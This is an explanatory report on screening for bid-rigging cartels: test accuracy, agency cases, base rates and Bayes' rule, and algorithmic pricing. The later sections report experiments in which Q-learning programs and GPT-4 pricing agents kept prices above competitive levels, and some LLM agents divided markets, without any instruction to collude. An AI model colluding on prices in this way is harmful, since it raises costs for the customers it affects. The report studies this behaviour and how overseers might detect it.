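The researchers trained the network on all the markets but one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for each market. They began with four Swiss markets and four from the Japanese region of Okinawa, then added Brazil, Finland and Sweden. The paper's abstract gives the larger set as 12 markets, but the results cover 11. They also tested the network on school milk tenders from Ohio, which they had kept out of the training data. For comparison, they ran a standard combination of algorithms that analyzes each tender separately.

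The accuracy figures below are averages across markets, except for Ohio. The other columns pool the tenders from all the markets in each test.

| Test | Rigged tenders flagged (sensitivity) | Honest tenders flagged (false positive rate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithms, 8 markets | 1,303 of 1,744 (75%) | 414 of 1,168 (35%) | 76% |
| Graph network, 8 markets | 1,599 of 1,744 (92%) | 106 of 1,168 (9%) | 91% |
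| Graph network, 11 markets | 1,752 of 2,061 (85%) | 270 of 1,706 (16%) | 84% |
| Graph network, Ohio school milk | 44 of 200 (22%) | 186 of 692 (27%) | 62% |

In the eight Swiss and Okinawan markets, linking the tenders cut the network's false positive rate from 35 to 9 percent and helped it catch more of the rigged tenders, in markets it had not been trained on. The three added markets were harder. The network missed 36 of 124 rigged tenders in Sweden, where courts had found only scattered local agreements, and 16 of 32 in Brazil.

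In Ohio the network did worse than chance, since it flagged honest tenders more often than rigged ones. Most of the milk tenders had only three bids, too few to show much of a pattern, and cartel members may often have stayed out of a tender altogether. The researchers think a screen may work better across countries within one industry than across industries. Applying a screen developed on sealed bids for roadworks to pricing software would be an even bigger change, because rents and room rates can change every day.

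Even within road construction, the false positive rate varied a great deal. The network flagged between 1 and 6 percent of 1,245 California paving tenders, where nobody has uncovered a cartel. In Finland it flagged 98 of 310 honest tenders, or 32 percent. Harrington and Imhof suggest that an authority should look more closely at a region or group of firms when the screen flags 20 to 50 percent of its tenders. That rule would have brought honest Finnish firms under scrutiny. An authority that uses the screen in a new country does not know beforehand whether the false positive rate will be closer to California's or Finland's.

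Another way to make a screen general is to train it on many kinds of cartel at once. *Public procurement cartels*, by Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues, uses data on 73 proven cartels from seven European countries and compares contracts that the convicted firms won during the cartel with contracts they won afterward. Public databases in many countries omit losing bids, so the team relied mostly on cruder signs, such as the number of bidders, joint bids, and whether the winner used subcontractors. Accuracy was 70 to 84 percent, compared with more than 90 percent when they trained and tested on a single cartel.

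Some of the 73 cartels had raised the number of bidders with sham bids, and others had lowered it by not bidding. No single sign worked for all of them, but combining the signs worked reasonably well. Adding cartels from other countries usually improved accuracy within a country, though unevenly. Spain supplied 4,681 of the 6,548 cartel contracts and the two Portuguese cartels supplied 56, so the overall result reflects accuracy on Spanish cartels more than on Portuguese ones.

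### What the accuracy figures leave out

Accuracy combines false positives and misses into one number, which can make a useless screen look good. In the Ohio data, a screen that never flagged anything would have been 78 percent accurate, because 692 of the 892 tenders were honest. In the smallest of the four Swiss markets, 172 of 210 tenders were rigged, so a screen that flagged every tender would have been 82 percent accurate. The graph network was 78 percent accurate in that market in the eight-market test. It flagged almost half of the honest tenders, perhaps because the same few firms bid throughout and the network blended honest tenders with rigged ones held shortly before.

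A São Paulo study shows how another common summary of accuracy can mislead. In *Screening for Bid Rigging with Frequent Losers in Public Procurement*, Genicolo-Martins and Furquim de Azevedo looked for firms that bid unusually often but never won, on the theory that some of them exist to submit cover bids. They checked the screen against firms' participation in tenders linked to the competition authority's cases. They measured the chance that the screen ranks a randomly chosen linked firm above a randomly chosen other firm, so a coin toss would score 0.5. The screen scored 0.94 overall, but only 0.54 among firms that had bid a similar number of times. Most of its apparent accuracy arose because firms that bid often appear in more tenders of every kind.

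The test samples also contain far more collusion than an authority would expect to find. In the eight Swiss and Okinawan markets, 60 percent of the tenders were rigged, and in the 73-cartel data, 42 percent of the contracts were collusive. Proz and Huber discarded honest tenders until half of their sample was collusive, a standard way to help an algorithm learn. Where rigging is rarer, a screen's sensitivity and false positive rate may stay the same, but a larger share of its flags will be wrong. Fazekas and colleagues later scored about 3.3 million contracts. If most of those are honest, even a 5 percent false positive rate would mean more than 100,000 false flags.

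The labels marking tenders as rigged or honest are uncertain. Japan's competition authority established collusion only in the Okinawan market for the largest contracts. For the other three markets, Imhof and colleagues counted tenders from before the investigation as rigged, partly because an earlier screen had classified 90 percent of such tenders as collusive. Those markets supply 496 of the 1,744 tenders labeled rigged, so the test partly measures whether two related screens agree. In the market for the smallest contracts, the network flagged 36 of 143 tenders labeled honest, but some of those flags may be correct, because some firms there may have continued to collude.

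Fazekas and colleagues had to label contracts more loosely because court records often didn't identify the rigged contracts precisely enough to match them with the procurement data. They counted every contract a convicted firm won during the cartel period as collusive, whatever the product. Some of those contracts must have been won honestly, and the scoring would have counted it as an error when an algorithm correctly cleared one.

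The bias toward cartels that were caught might make screens look more accurate than they are. In some of the Swiss cases, the firms met regularly, averaged their draft bids, and used that average to set the winning and losing bids. This probably leaves a clearer trace than a loose understanding would. The effect may not be large, though, because many cartels are discovered through confessions or tips. In the case of the Campania cartel, for example, the market's operator did not suspect collusion despite the high prices, because short-notice power normally costs more, and the investigation began only after an anonymous tip.

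The honest tenders are unusual too, since many come from firms that had recently stopped colluding, sometimes because an authority was investigating them. These firms may bid differently from firms that have never been in a cartel, so the false positive rate for ordinary firms could be higher or lower than in these tests. The California data are a better guide in this respect, although nobody can be certain that those tenders were honest.

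Imhof and colleagues tried many settings for their network and reported the best result. Average accuracy across the eight markets ranged from 79 to 91 percent, depending on how fast the network learned and how much of it they randomly switched off during training. They chose the settings using the same markets on which they report accuracy. An authority searching for unknown cartels can't do this because it doesn't know the right answers, so it should probably expect accuracy below 91 percent.

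### What happened when agencies used screens

The Swiss Competition Commission has the clearest example of a screen that started a successful case. It began developing its methods in 2008 to rely less on whistleblowers and complaints. It wanted to use public bid records, partly so that collecting the data would not alert suspects. David Imhof, Yavuz Karagök and Samuel Rutz described the resulting road-construction case in 2018.

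The commission first computed the coefficient of variation and the relative distance for tenders in the See-Gaster region. According to the OECD, these two screens were inconclusive, and the commission suspected that only some firms or tenders were involved. It picked tenders with a low coefficient of variation and a high relative distance, then looked for a group of firms that often bid in them. Next, it checked where those tenders were and which other firms worked in the area. Last, it compared the suspects' bids in pairs to see whether one firm bid high when the other bid low.

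The commission opened an investigation in April 2013 and in July 2016 fined eight firms a total of about 5 million Swiss francs. The firms had rigged bids from 2002 to 2009, so the screen found a cartel that had already ended. The case still shows that bid data alone can lead an authority to a cartel nobody had reported. But economists had to work through one region step by step to find it, which is very different from having an algorithm score millions of contracts.

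In 2006, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission launched the Bid Rigging Indicator Analysis System (BRIAS), which automatically gives each larger government contract a weighted score for the likelihood of collusion. A contract scores higher if, for example, there were few bidders, many bids exceeded the official estimate, or the winning bid was far below the others. Honest bidding in a small specialized trade can have the same features. BRIAS produced so many high scores that officials struggled to choose which cases to investigate.

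The Korean authority decided in 2015 to improve BRIAS and finished the work by 2018. Of the 16 sanctioned cases from 2007 to 2021, three came in the 11 years before 2018 and 13 in the four years after that. The improvements included a new search function and a more efficient link to the bidding data, so BRIAS may have become more useful without its scores becoming much more accurate.

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, built a broader tool called Cérebro. It combines public and private databases and runs statistical tests for cover bids, missing bids and firms that take turns winning. It also searches the bid documents for similar wording and examines their metadata, which may show that supposed rivals' bids came from the same computer. In 2018, CADE launched its first investigation based on Cérebro's findings, and the tool has since become its usual method for detecting bid rigging. Because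 Cérebro combines bid statistics with evidence from documents, its successes do not show how well the statistics would work alone.

Another Brazilian case began when an official buying fire-protection services noticed that two bidders had given the same contact email address, and then found a person who worked for both. CADE used that lead to choose which tenders to screen, and found suspicious patterns. A judge authorized raids on 14 companies, which was unusual in Brazil without a confession from a cartel member. Screening in South Africa's cement industry also provided grounds for a raid, after which cartel members came forward and the authority won convictions. In both countries the screen helped investigators obtain better evidence, which is easier than finding every cartel.

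The United Kingdom's attempt went badly. In December 2017 the CMA released an app, described on its *Screening for cartels* page, for public bodies to run on their own tenders. The app combined 12 tests of the number and pattern of bids, the prices, and the documents' origins into a suspicion score. *Worried about bid rigging in the public sector* (2017), a CMA blog post, told buyers whose check found nothing that they could "feel confident" about their procurement. That assurance was far too strong, because the later Ohio test shows that a screen can miss more than three-quarters of the rigged tenders in a market.

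The CMA withdrew the app in January 2020, partly because there was no central database of tenders, according to the OECD. Legal problems over who owned the data had led the CMA to give each buyer a separate copy, which could not use the tenders that other buyers had entered. If a cartel had spread its rigged contracts over ten towns, each town's copy would have contained only a small part of the pattern.

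The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells had criticized the app in a 2019 article whose title compared it to "cheating at solitaire." In the OECD's account of the debate, critics objected that the CMA had chosen and weighted the 12 tests arbitrarily, from theory, without training them on real cases, and that the tests ignored how each market worked. These are serious faults, but the Swiss screens also began with theory and a few past cases. The Swiss additionally had data covering a whole region and economists who could adjust the method when the first results were unclear.

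Denmark's competition authority tried to address both problems with a later tool, Bid Viewer. It trains an algorithm on proven cartels, tests it on a second set of proven cartels, and applies it to new tenders only if it passes. Bid Viewer also compares how often each firm wins with how often it would be expected to win. If a firm enters 40 tenders with four equally matched bidders in each, it should win about ten, so the tool would flag it for winning none or 30. Denmark has shared the tool with Spain and Sweden, and by 2022 the CMA was starting to use it.

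### Why agencies' success rates remain unknown

Interest in screening has grown partly because fewer cartel members are confessing. Applications for leniency, under which a firm reports its own cartel in return for a lower fine or none, fell by 64 percent worldwide between 2015 and 2020. But few agencies publish their screens' success rates. The public knows about 16 sanctioned cases for BRIAS but not how many high scores officials investigated without finding anything, so its success rate could be 16 in 20 or 16 in 2,000.

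Even fuller records would leave some uncertainty about how much credit the screens deserve. A complaint might have exposed a flagged cartel anyway, in which case the screen only saved time. A well-publicized screen might also discourage firms from colluding, and the cartels it prevented would never appear among its flags.

An authority could estimate how many cartels its screen misses by investigating a random sample of the markets the screen cleared. This would be expensive, because if one in 100 cleared markets contained a cartel, the authority would have to investigate about 100 markets for each cartel it found. The investigations would also have to be thorough enough to find cartels that leave little trace in the bids, or the authority would wrongly count some markets with cartels as competitive.

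## Why most flags are false when the harm is rare

Most markets an authority screens have no cartel, and even a good screen flags some of them. If cartels are rare enough, these false flags outnumber the true ones. Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues (2023) call this the false positive paradox in *The value of screening tools in cartel cases*. The same problem arises when doctors test mostly healthy people for a rare disease, but doctors usually know how often a blood test errs. Authorities don't know the error rates of cartel screens, because cartels vary more than patients do and there are few proven cases to learn from.

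### Bayes' rule in whole numbers

The positive predictive value of a screen is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. To calculate it, suppose an authority screens *N* markets. Call the base rate *b*, the sensitivity *s* and the false positive rate *f*. The screen produces *N* × *b* × *s* true flags and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* false ones. Dividing the true flags by all the flags cancels *N*:

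positive predictive value = (*b* × *s*) ÷ [*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

The table shows how a hypothetical screen would classify 1,000 markets. The screen flags 84 percent of the markets with a cartel and 16 percent of those without one. These rates are based on the 84 percent accuracy that Huber and Imhof reported for Swiss tenders, and they assume that the screen has the same error rate in both kinds of market.

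| Base rate | Markets with a cartel | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 158 | 5% |
| 5% | 50 | 42 | 152 | 22% |
| 10% | 100 | 84 | 144 | 37% |
| 50% | 500 | 420 | 80 | 84% |

The bottom row resembles the samples researchers use to test screens, in which about half the tenders are rigged. If an authority used the same screen in an economy where 1 percent of markets had a cartel, 19 of every 20 flags would be wrong.

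Catching more of the cartels would barely help. A screen that flagged all 10 would still raise 158 false flags, and only 6 percent of its flags would be right. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more. For half the flags to be right at a 1 percent base rate, the screen could wrongly flag only about 8 of the 990 markets without cartels, a false positive rate of about 0.85 percent. The graph network that Imhof and colleagues tested at best came close to that rate in California and was far above it in Finland.

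Another remedy is to raise the base rate by running a structural screen first, as Arve and colleagues also suggest. If one in ten of the selected markets had a cartel, 37 percent of the later flags would be right. But Harrington doubts that structural screens select markets well, and any cartels in the excluded markets would go undetected.

### Combining screens

An authority can also require two screens to agree. The effect is easiest to see if Bayes' rule is written in odds, meaning the number of harmful cases for each harmless one:

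odds after a flag = odds before × (*s* ÷ *f*)

In the example, *s* ÷ *f* is 84 ÷ 16, or 5.25, so a flag multiplies the odds of a cartel by 5.25. A flag from a second, equally accurate screen multiplies them by 5.25 again if the screens are independent, meaning that their mistakes are unrelated. The next table shows the results for 1,000 markets with 10 cartels when several such screens must all agree.

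| Screens that must agree | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 158.4 | 5% |
| 2 | 7.1 | 25.3 | 22% |
| 3 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 59% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 88% |

The second screen removes 133 false flags and the third only 21. Arve and colleagues find the same pattern in a similar example and recommend two screens as a practical routine. But each added screen misses some cartels, and after four screens half of them go undetected.

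Real screens are seldom close to independent, because analysts compute most of them from the same bids. The honest paving firm with its own asphalt plant, bidding against rivals that share a supplier, could trigger both the coefficient of variation and relative distance screens.

Correlation between the two screens can greatly reduce the share of flags that are right. If their flags have a correlation of 0.5 among honest markets, a market that wrongly tripped the first screen has a 58 percent chance of tripping the second, compared with 16 percent if the screens were independent. With the same correlation among cartels, about 8 cartels and 92 honest markets would trip both screens, so only 8 percent of the flags would be right instead of 22 percent.

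Arve and colleagues also simulated correlated screens. They applied up to four screens to 10,000 tenders and repeated the exercise 50 times. Each screen wrongly flagged a quarter of the honest tenders, and correlations between screens ranged from 0.65 to 0.85. Adding screens still reduced false positives, and the second screen still helped most. They conclude that correlation does not change their result. They are right about the direction of the effect, but whether a second screen is worth having depends on the size of the improvement, and the simulation measures only false positives, not how many more cartels are missed as screens are added.

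They also argue that two agreeing screens should give an authority reasonable grounds for a surprise inspection. Whether that is wise depends on how common cartels are. If 10 percent of markets had a cartel, about three-quarters of inspections prompted by two independent screens would find one. If only 1 percent did, nearly four in five inspections would be at honest firms.

Evidence can also accumulate over repeated tenders. If the example screen judged tenders one at a time, it would flag about 8 of 50 honest tenders in a region. Harrington and Imhof advise a closer look when 20 percent are flagged, which here means 10 tenders. About 27 percent of honest regions would reach that threshold by chance, but almost none would reach 25 flagged tenders. This calculation also assumes that the screen's mistakes are independent, which is unrealistic where the same few firms keep bidding in the same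 way, as in the smallest Swiss market.

A second test is more informative when it uses different evidence than the first. Brazil's Cérebro, for example, examines the metadata of bid documents, which do not depend on the price of asphalt.

### Why nobody knows how many cartels there are

All of these calculations require a base rate, and nobody knows the base rate for cartels. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Are Antitrust Officials Using a Flawed Framework to Find Cartels*, Harrington contrasted cartels with crimes that victims report. A cartel's customers may never learn that they overpaid. If an authority starts uncovering more cartels, it may have become better at finding them, or there may be more to find.

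Economists have tried to get around this by estimating how likely a cartel is to be caught in a given year. In *Price Fixing*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) used the lifespans of convicted US cartels to estimate that the annual chance of indictment was at most 13 to 17 percent. If cartels end at a constant rate, that rate is one divided by their average life, so an average life of 5.8 years implies that about 17 percent end each year. In *Cartels*, Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008) applied the method to cartels convicted by the European Commission since 1969 and got about 13 percent.

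*A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011) uses a method that biologists developed to count animals. Suppose a biologist tags 100 fish, releases them, and later catches 50 fish, 10 of which have tags. Tagged fish make up a fifth of the second catch, so they are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake, which puts the total at about 500. Ormosi's version follows firms over time. If the Commission caught a firm in 1990 and again in 1996, the model assumes the firm could have been caught at any time in between, so the years between count as failures to catch it.

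His data covered 492 firms, 94 of them repeat offenders. Between 1985 and 2005, the annual chance of catching a colluding firm was below 20 percent in all but three years and often below 10 percent. *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) reviews these and later studies and finds estimates from 10 to 23 percent. Using Bryant and Eckard's method, Galano and García Oré estimate 18 to 31 percent for Peru.

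Harrington and Wei show in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that the estimates based on duration do not measure detection, even though these figures look consistent. A cartel can end because an authority catches it or because its members fall out, so the average life of convicted cartels measures how often cartels end for either reason. In their simplest model, a cartel has a chance *k* of collapsing each year and a chance *q* of discovery, so its chance of surviving the year is (1 − *k*) × (1 − *q*). Data on discovered cartels can be used to estimate that product, but not *k* or *q* separately.

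Imagine two countries where 17 percent of cartels end each year. In one, cartels never collapse by themselves, so the authority eventually catches them all. In the other, the authority has a 1 percent chance of discovering a cartel in any year and about 16 percent collapse, so 94 percent are never discovered. Discovered cartels would last about six years on average in both countries, so Bryant and Eckard's method would give the same result for both.

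Many economists have missed that the duration of caught cartels doesn't show how many others there are. Harrington and Wei cite a 2014 brief to a US appeals court in which a group of economists and professors used the duration studies to suggest that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected. Harrington admits that he misread the 15 percent figure himself. Data on caught cartels can still indicate how long the others last, because he and Wei found, after allowing for differences among cartels, that the two groups last about equally long.

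This objection applies less to Ormosi's method because it estimates survival and capture separately. But the method still describes only firms that the Commission caught at least once. Firms that hide better never enter the data, so he too treats his estimates as an upper limit.

This uncertainty also makes it hard to know what share of flags are right. Suppose an authority uncovers five cartels a year in an economy of 10,000 markets. If those five are 15 percent of active cartels, about 33 cartels are active, and fewer than 2 percent of the example screen's flags would be right. If they are 1.5 percent, about 333 are active, and 15 percent of the flags would be right.

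The closest thing to a measured base rate for cartels comes from Finland, where they were legal for decades and the government kept a register of them, so firms had little reason to hide them. Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen found in *Cartels Uncovered* that 69 percent of 193 manufacturing industries had a known nationwide cartel at some time between 1951 and 1990. Their model, which allows for unregistered cartels, implies that nearly all the industries had one by the end of the 1980s. This shows how common cartels can become when they are legal, but the rate today must depend on how well the law deters them.

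### When a flag is worth investigating

A screen with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. If a flagged market has probability *p* of containing a cartel, an investigation costs *C*, and stopping the cartel would save its customers *L*, then investigating saves more than it costs on average when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*. *C* should include what honest firms spend on lawyers and lose in reputation.

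Cartels can be expensive enough to justify many failed investigations. Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026), in *Swimming in Dark Water*, cite typical overcharges of 15 to 30 percent and estimate that the road-building cartel in Ticino raised prices by at least 45 percent. The rigged contracts in their data were worth 248 million francs over just over six years. At 45 percent, about 77 million francs of that was overcharge, or about 12 million a year. If an investigation cost 1 million francs and would end such a cartel a year sooner, it would be justified in any market with more than an 8 percent chance of containing one. If it would end the cartel two years sooner, a 4 percent chance would be enough, so the example screen's 5 percent would justify an investigation.

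Since the base rate is unknown, an authority can also calculate what base rate a given hit rate would require. For the example screen to reach an 8 percent hit rate, about one market in 60 must have a cartel. Officials who cannot estimate the true rate may still have a view on whether it is above or below one in 60.

The same reasoning helps in choosing a threshold. Suppose a stricter setting of the example screen catches only 50 percent of cartels but wrongly flags only 2 percent of honest markets. Of 1,000 markets with 10 cartels, it would flag 5 cartels and about 20 honest markets, so a fifth of its flags would be right. Returning to the looser setting would catch about 3 more cartels but require 142 more investigations, or roughly 42 for each extra cartel. The looser setting's overall average of 20 investigations per cartel understates how many each extra cartel requires. At 1 million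 francs per investigation, the additional flags would be worth pursuing only if a cartel like Ticino's would otherwise have run for another three and a half years.

Arve and colleagues consider false positives worse than misses, because a false flag ties up investigators who could be pursuing a real cartel, while a missed cartel may still come to light later. That makes sense for an agency short of staff. If it could investigate only 10 of the example's 167 flags and picked them at random, it would have about a 60 percent chance of finding no cartel, so it should start with the highest scores. But the argument leaves out what customers pay while a missed cartel continues, which was a lot in Ticino.

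A weak screen may also be a good first step when the second step is quick. The screen in the example reduces the number of markets the agency would have to investigate to find one cartel from 100 to 20. If a day of desk research then cleared nine in ten of the false flags and wrongly cleared one in ten of the true ones, about a third of the remaining flags would point to real cartels. South Korea's BRIAS ran into trouble partly because officials had no easy way to choose among its high scores.

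Deterrence could add to a screen's value. *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, by Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi, estimates that enforcement prevents at least half of all potential cartel harm, seven times as much as it detects. That estimate covers all enforcement, including fines and leniency, so it does not show how much a screen contributes. A screen deters firms only to the extent that colluding makes a flag more likely. If honest firms were investigated nearly as often as cartels, they would gain little protection by staying honest.

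### AI harms without a known base rate

For most harms that AI systems cause, overseers have even fewer proven cases to learn from. Courts have proven a few hundred cartels, with dates and members, but there is no similar collection of shopping agents that steered their users toward worse deals, or of cities where pricing software demonstrably raised rents. Without such labeled cases, nobody can measure a screen's sensitivity or false positive rate. Harrington and Imhof advise analysts who lack them to look for markers, structural breaks and anomalies instead. These methods can still produce flags, but they don't show how many of the flags are right.

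The base rate depends on what is counted. For shopping agents, it could be the share of agents that ever steer a user, the share of users affected, or the share of purchases steered. If one agent in 50 is faulty, the share of agents is 2 percent. If that agent handles few purchases and steers only some of them, the share of purchases could be one in 100,000, and almost every flag from a screen of individual purchases would be false. The overseer would have a far better chance of detecting the faulty agent by screening each agent's purchases as a group.

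Model updates quickly make any estimate outdated. A road-building cartel may use the same method for years, but a developer can change the model behind an agent overnight. The new version might steer users more or less often, which would change the base rate, or steer them differently, perhaps by leaving out cheap offers that the old version ranked low. A screen trained on the old version could then miss the harm, and an innocent change in how the agent shops could cause many false flags.

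Harm is easier to detect when many buildings share the same software, because a fault may affect all of them at once. Suppose 1,000 apartment buildings in many cities run the same version of a pricing program, and the overseer applies the example screen to each. If the program is harmless, about 160 buildings will be flagged by mistake. If it inflates rents everywhere, about 840 will be flagged. A single flag is weak evidence, but the total would easily distinguish the two cases, even if harmful programs were very rare. The overseer would need to know which buildings run that version and to rule out a housing shortage that affected them all.

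## What prices reveal when algorithms set them

Cartel screens are used to detect signs that people have coordinated their prices. Pricing algorithms make those signs harder to interpret, because in experiments they have learned to charge more than the competitive price without any agreement, communication or instruction to collude. Researchers have since looked for the same effect in real markets, mainly German gasoline and American rental housing.

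### How an algorithm learns to keep prices high

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two competing firms that let a program choose their prices by Q-learning, a form of trial and error. The program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation is the pair of prices the two firms charged last time. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each round the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

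new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + γ × best score in the new situation)

The constant α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ sets how much future profit counts. The program picks prices mostly at random at first, but later it almost always charges the price with the highest score.

In the simulated market each unit costs a firm 1 to make. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, put the competitive price at about 1.47 and the price a monopolist would charge for both products at about 1.92. A firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells to this share of customers:

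share = e^((2 − *p*) ÷ 0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − *p*) ÷ 0.25) + e^((2 − *r*) ÷ 0.25) + 1]

The 1 at the end represents customers who buy from neither firm. For 100 potential customers, the formula gives these profits per round:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

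If both firms charge 1.92, either could gain about 7 in the next round by cutting its price to 1.66. But if the rival retaliates and both then charge 1.47 for one round, the firm that cut first loses about 12. A program that has learned that price cuts lead to retaliation will keep charging 1.92.

Calvano's programs learned to behave this way. They settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, though nobody had programmed it to retaliate, and both then gradually returned to high prices. But the programs learned very slowly. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a working paper on German gasoline (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), profits in Calvano's simulations barely changed for the first 500,000 rounds. At one round a minute, that is almost a year, and few firms would let a program experiment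 with their prices for so long.

### Language models get there faster

Large language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set each firm's price in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit. The agents could not communicate, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer.

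The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. The first ended by warning the agent not to undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. A compliance lawyer would probably have approved either wording, but both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the first prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price.

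To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with one of these sentences, and had it set the price again, which led to a substantially higher price. Plans to avoid a price war were therefore at least part of the cause.

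An overseer with only price data could not have done this. Fish and colleagues point out that prices show what the agents did, but not how they would have responded to a price cut. If neither agent cuts its price, the data may contain no retaliation.

Fish and colleagues did their original runs in December 2023 and January 2024. They got the same result again with GPT-5.2, and also when the two firms used different agents or faced unequal or noisy demand. Lee and Park tested nine models and found that all three proprietary ones kept prices above the competitive level even with three firms in the market, where coordination should be harder. Agents can also collude without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that sold several products divided the market between them.

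### When the effect shrinks or disappears

Most of these experiments make both firms set their prices at the same moment, which real shops rarely do. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let two Q-learning programs change prices at random times. They varied the probability *q* that when one program updates its price, the other does too. They measured the outcome with a standard index:

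collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

With the profits in the table above, firms that averaged 31 would score (31 − 22) ÷ (34 − 22), or 0.75.

The effect of timing depended on what the programs knew about each other:

| What each program sees | Both always update together (*q* = 1) | Independent timing (*q* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its rival | High prices at low rates of experimentation | Roughly competitive prices |
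| Rival's average price since its own last update | High prices, with retaliation | Little collusion |
| Rival's current price | High prices, with retaliation | High prices, with retaliation |

Pricing programs that cannot observe a rival's prices cannot retaliate against a price cut, so their high prices need another explanation. When two such programs both charge a low price, the score each assigns to that price falls. If they update at the same time, they tend to switch back to a high price together. If only one switches, it loses customers to the other and soon returns to the low price. It seems a stretch to call this collusion, and the effect probably matters little in shops, where prices change at different times.

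Programs with access to each other's current prices are more worrying, because in the simulations they colluded regardless of timing. German gasoline stations have to report a price change within a minute, and websites and apps then publish it, so a pricing program there has access to its rivals' current prices. But the simulations involved only two firms and one type of algorithm. Conjeaud and colleagues also cite work in which more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learning without colluding, and in which Q-learning programs stopped colluding outside the environment they were trained in. Nobody can tell from such experiments how common the effect is in real markets.

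Some sellers' programs ignore competitors altogether and learn only from their own prices and sales. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied whether this leads to high prices. In one of their simulated markets, a seller's average sales are

sales = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

With no production costs, the competitive price is about 1.56 and the monopoly price is about 2.08. Suppose the two sellers' prices have happened to rise and fall together. Whenever both rose by 1, each seller lost only 0.6 units, because its rival's increase sent some customers back. A seller that ignores its rival will conclude that its customers are less sensitive to price than they are. Its best price then seems to be 2.5 ÷ (2 × 0.6), or about 2.08, so it reaches the monopoly price through a statistical mistake, without any threat of retaliation.

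If sellers that ignored their rivals gradually stopped experimenting, their prices could settle anywhere. In three runs with identical settings, Wu and Zeevi got a nearly competitive outcome, a nearly monopolistic one and one in between. If the sellers kept experimenting, prices became competitive. Sellers that tracked their rivals earned more than those that didn't, and prices also became competitive when all sellers tracked their rivals. Wu and Zeevi therefore doubt that ignoring rivals reliably leads to high prices.

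Watching rivals thus leads to competition in Wu and Zeevi's model but can sustain collusion among Q-learning programs. The likely reason is that Wu and Zeevi's sellers maximize revenue only for the next round, so they never give up profit to punish a rival, whereas Q-learning programs take future profits into account. An overseer who learned that a pricing program tracks competitors would still not know whether it takes future profits into account.

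### The German gasoline study

The most important evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). Because German gasoline stations had to report their price changes, the researchers had data on almost every change at about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018. Trade publications suggested that AI pricing software had become widely available there in 2017, but the researchers had no record of which stations used it, so they inferred this from the prices.

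Two of the researchers describe the published method in an article of the same name, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). For each station, the team looked for structural breaks in four behaviors: how often it changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how it reacted to crude oil prices, and how it reacted to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the most likely dates of at least two breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks occurred in the summer of 2017.

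The researchers then compared margins, meaning the retail price less taxes and the wholesale price. Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a well-managed station might be more likely both to buy software and to earn good margins. They therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. They chose the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters help with new technology regardless of conditions at any one station.

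By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent, and by much more at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 percent. In the 2021 version, margins in two-station markets rose by 38 percent, or 3.2 cents a liter. Gasoline cost about 1.36 euros a liter, so drivers paid only 2 or 3 percent more.

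The 2021 version used three behaviors instead of four and got somewhat different figures, but it reports the uncertainty in detail. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from its standard errors.

| Stations compared | Change in margin (cents per liter) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter with no competitor in its postal code | +0.3 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| Adopter with at least one competitor | +0.9 | +0.5 to +1.3 |
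| Two-station market, one adopted | −0.8 | −2.4 to +0.8 |
| Two-station market, both adopted | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |

The comparison between stations with and without competitors does not clearly show that the software weakened competition. If the software had only predicted demand better, isolated stations should have gained too, but the first two ranges overlap so much that this version cannot rule out equal gains. The results for two-station markets are better evidence, though they depend on only about 100 of roughly 1,300 markets, those where both stations eventually adopted the software.

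Changes in behavior support the collusion explanation. After both stations had adopted pricing programs, the chance that one would match the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but the chance of matching a price increase did not rise similarly. Margins took about a year to rise clearly, which fits programs that slowly learn to retaliate. If the programs had merely been bad at competing, margins should have started high and fallen as the programs improved.

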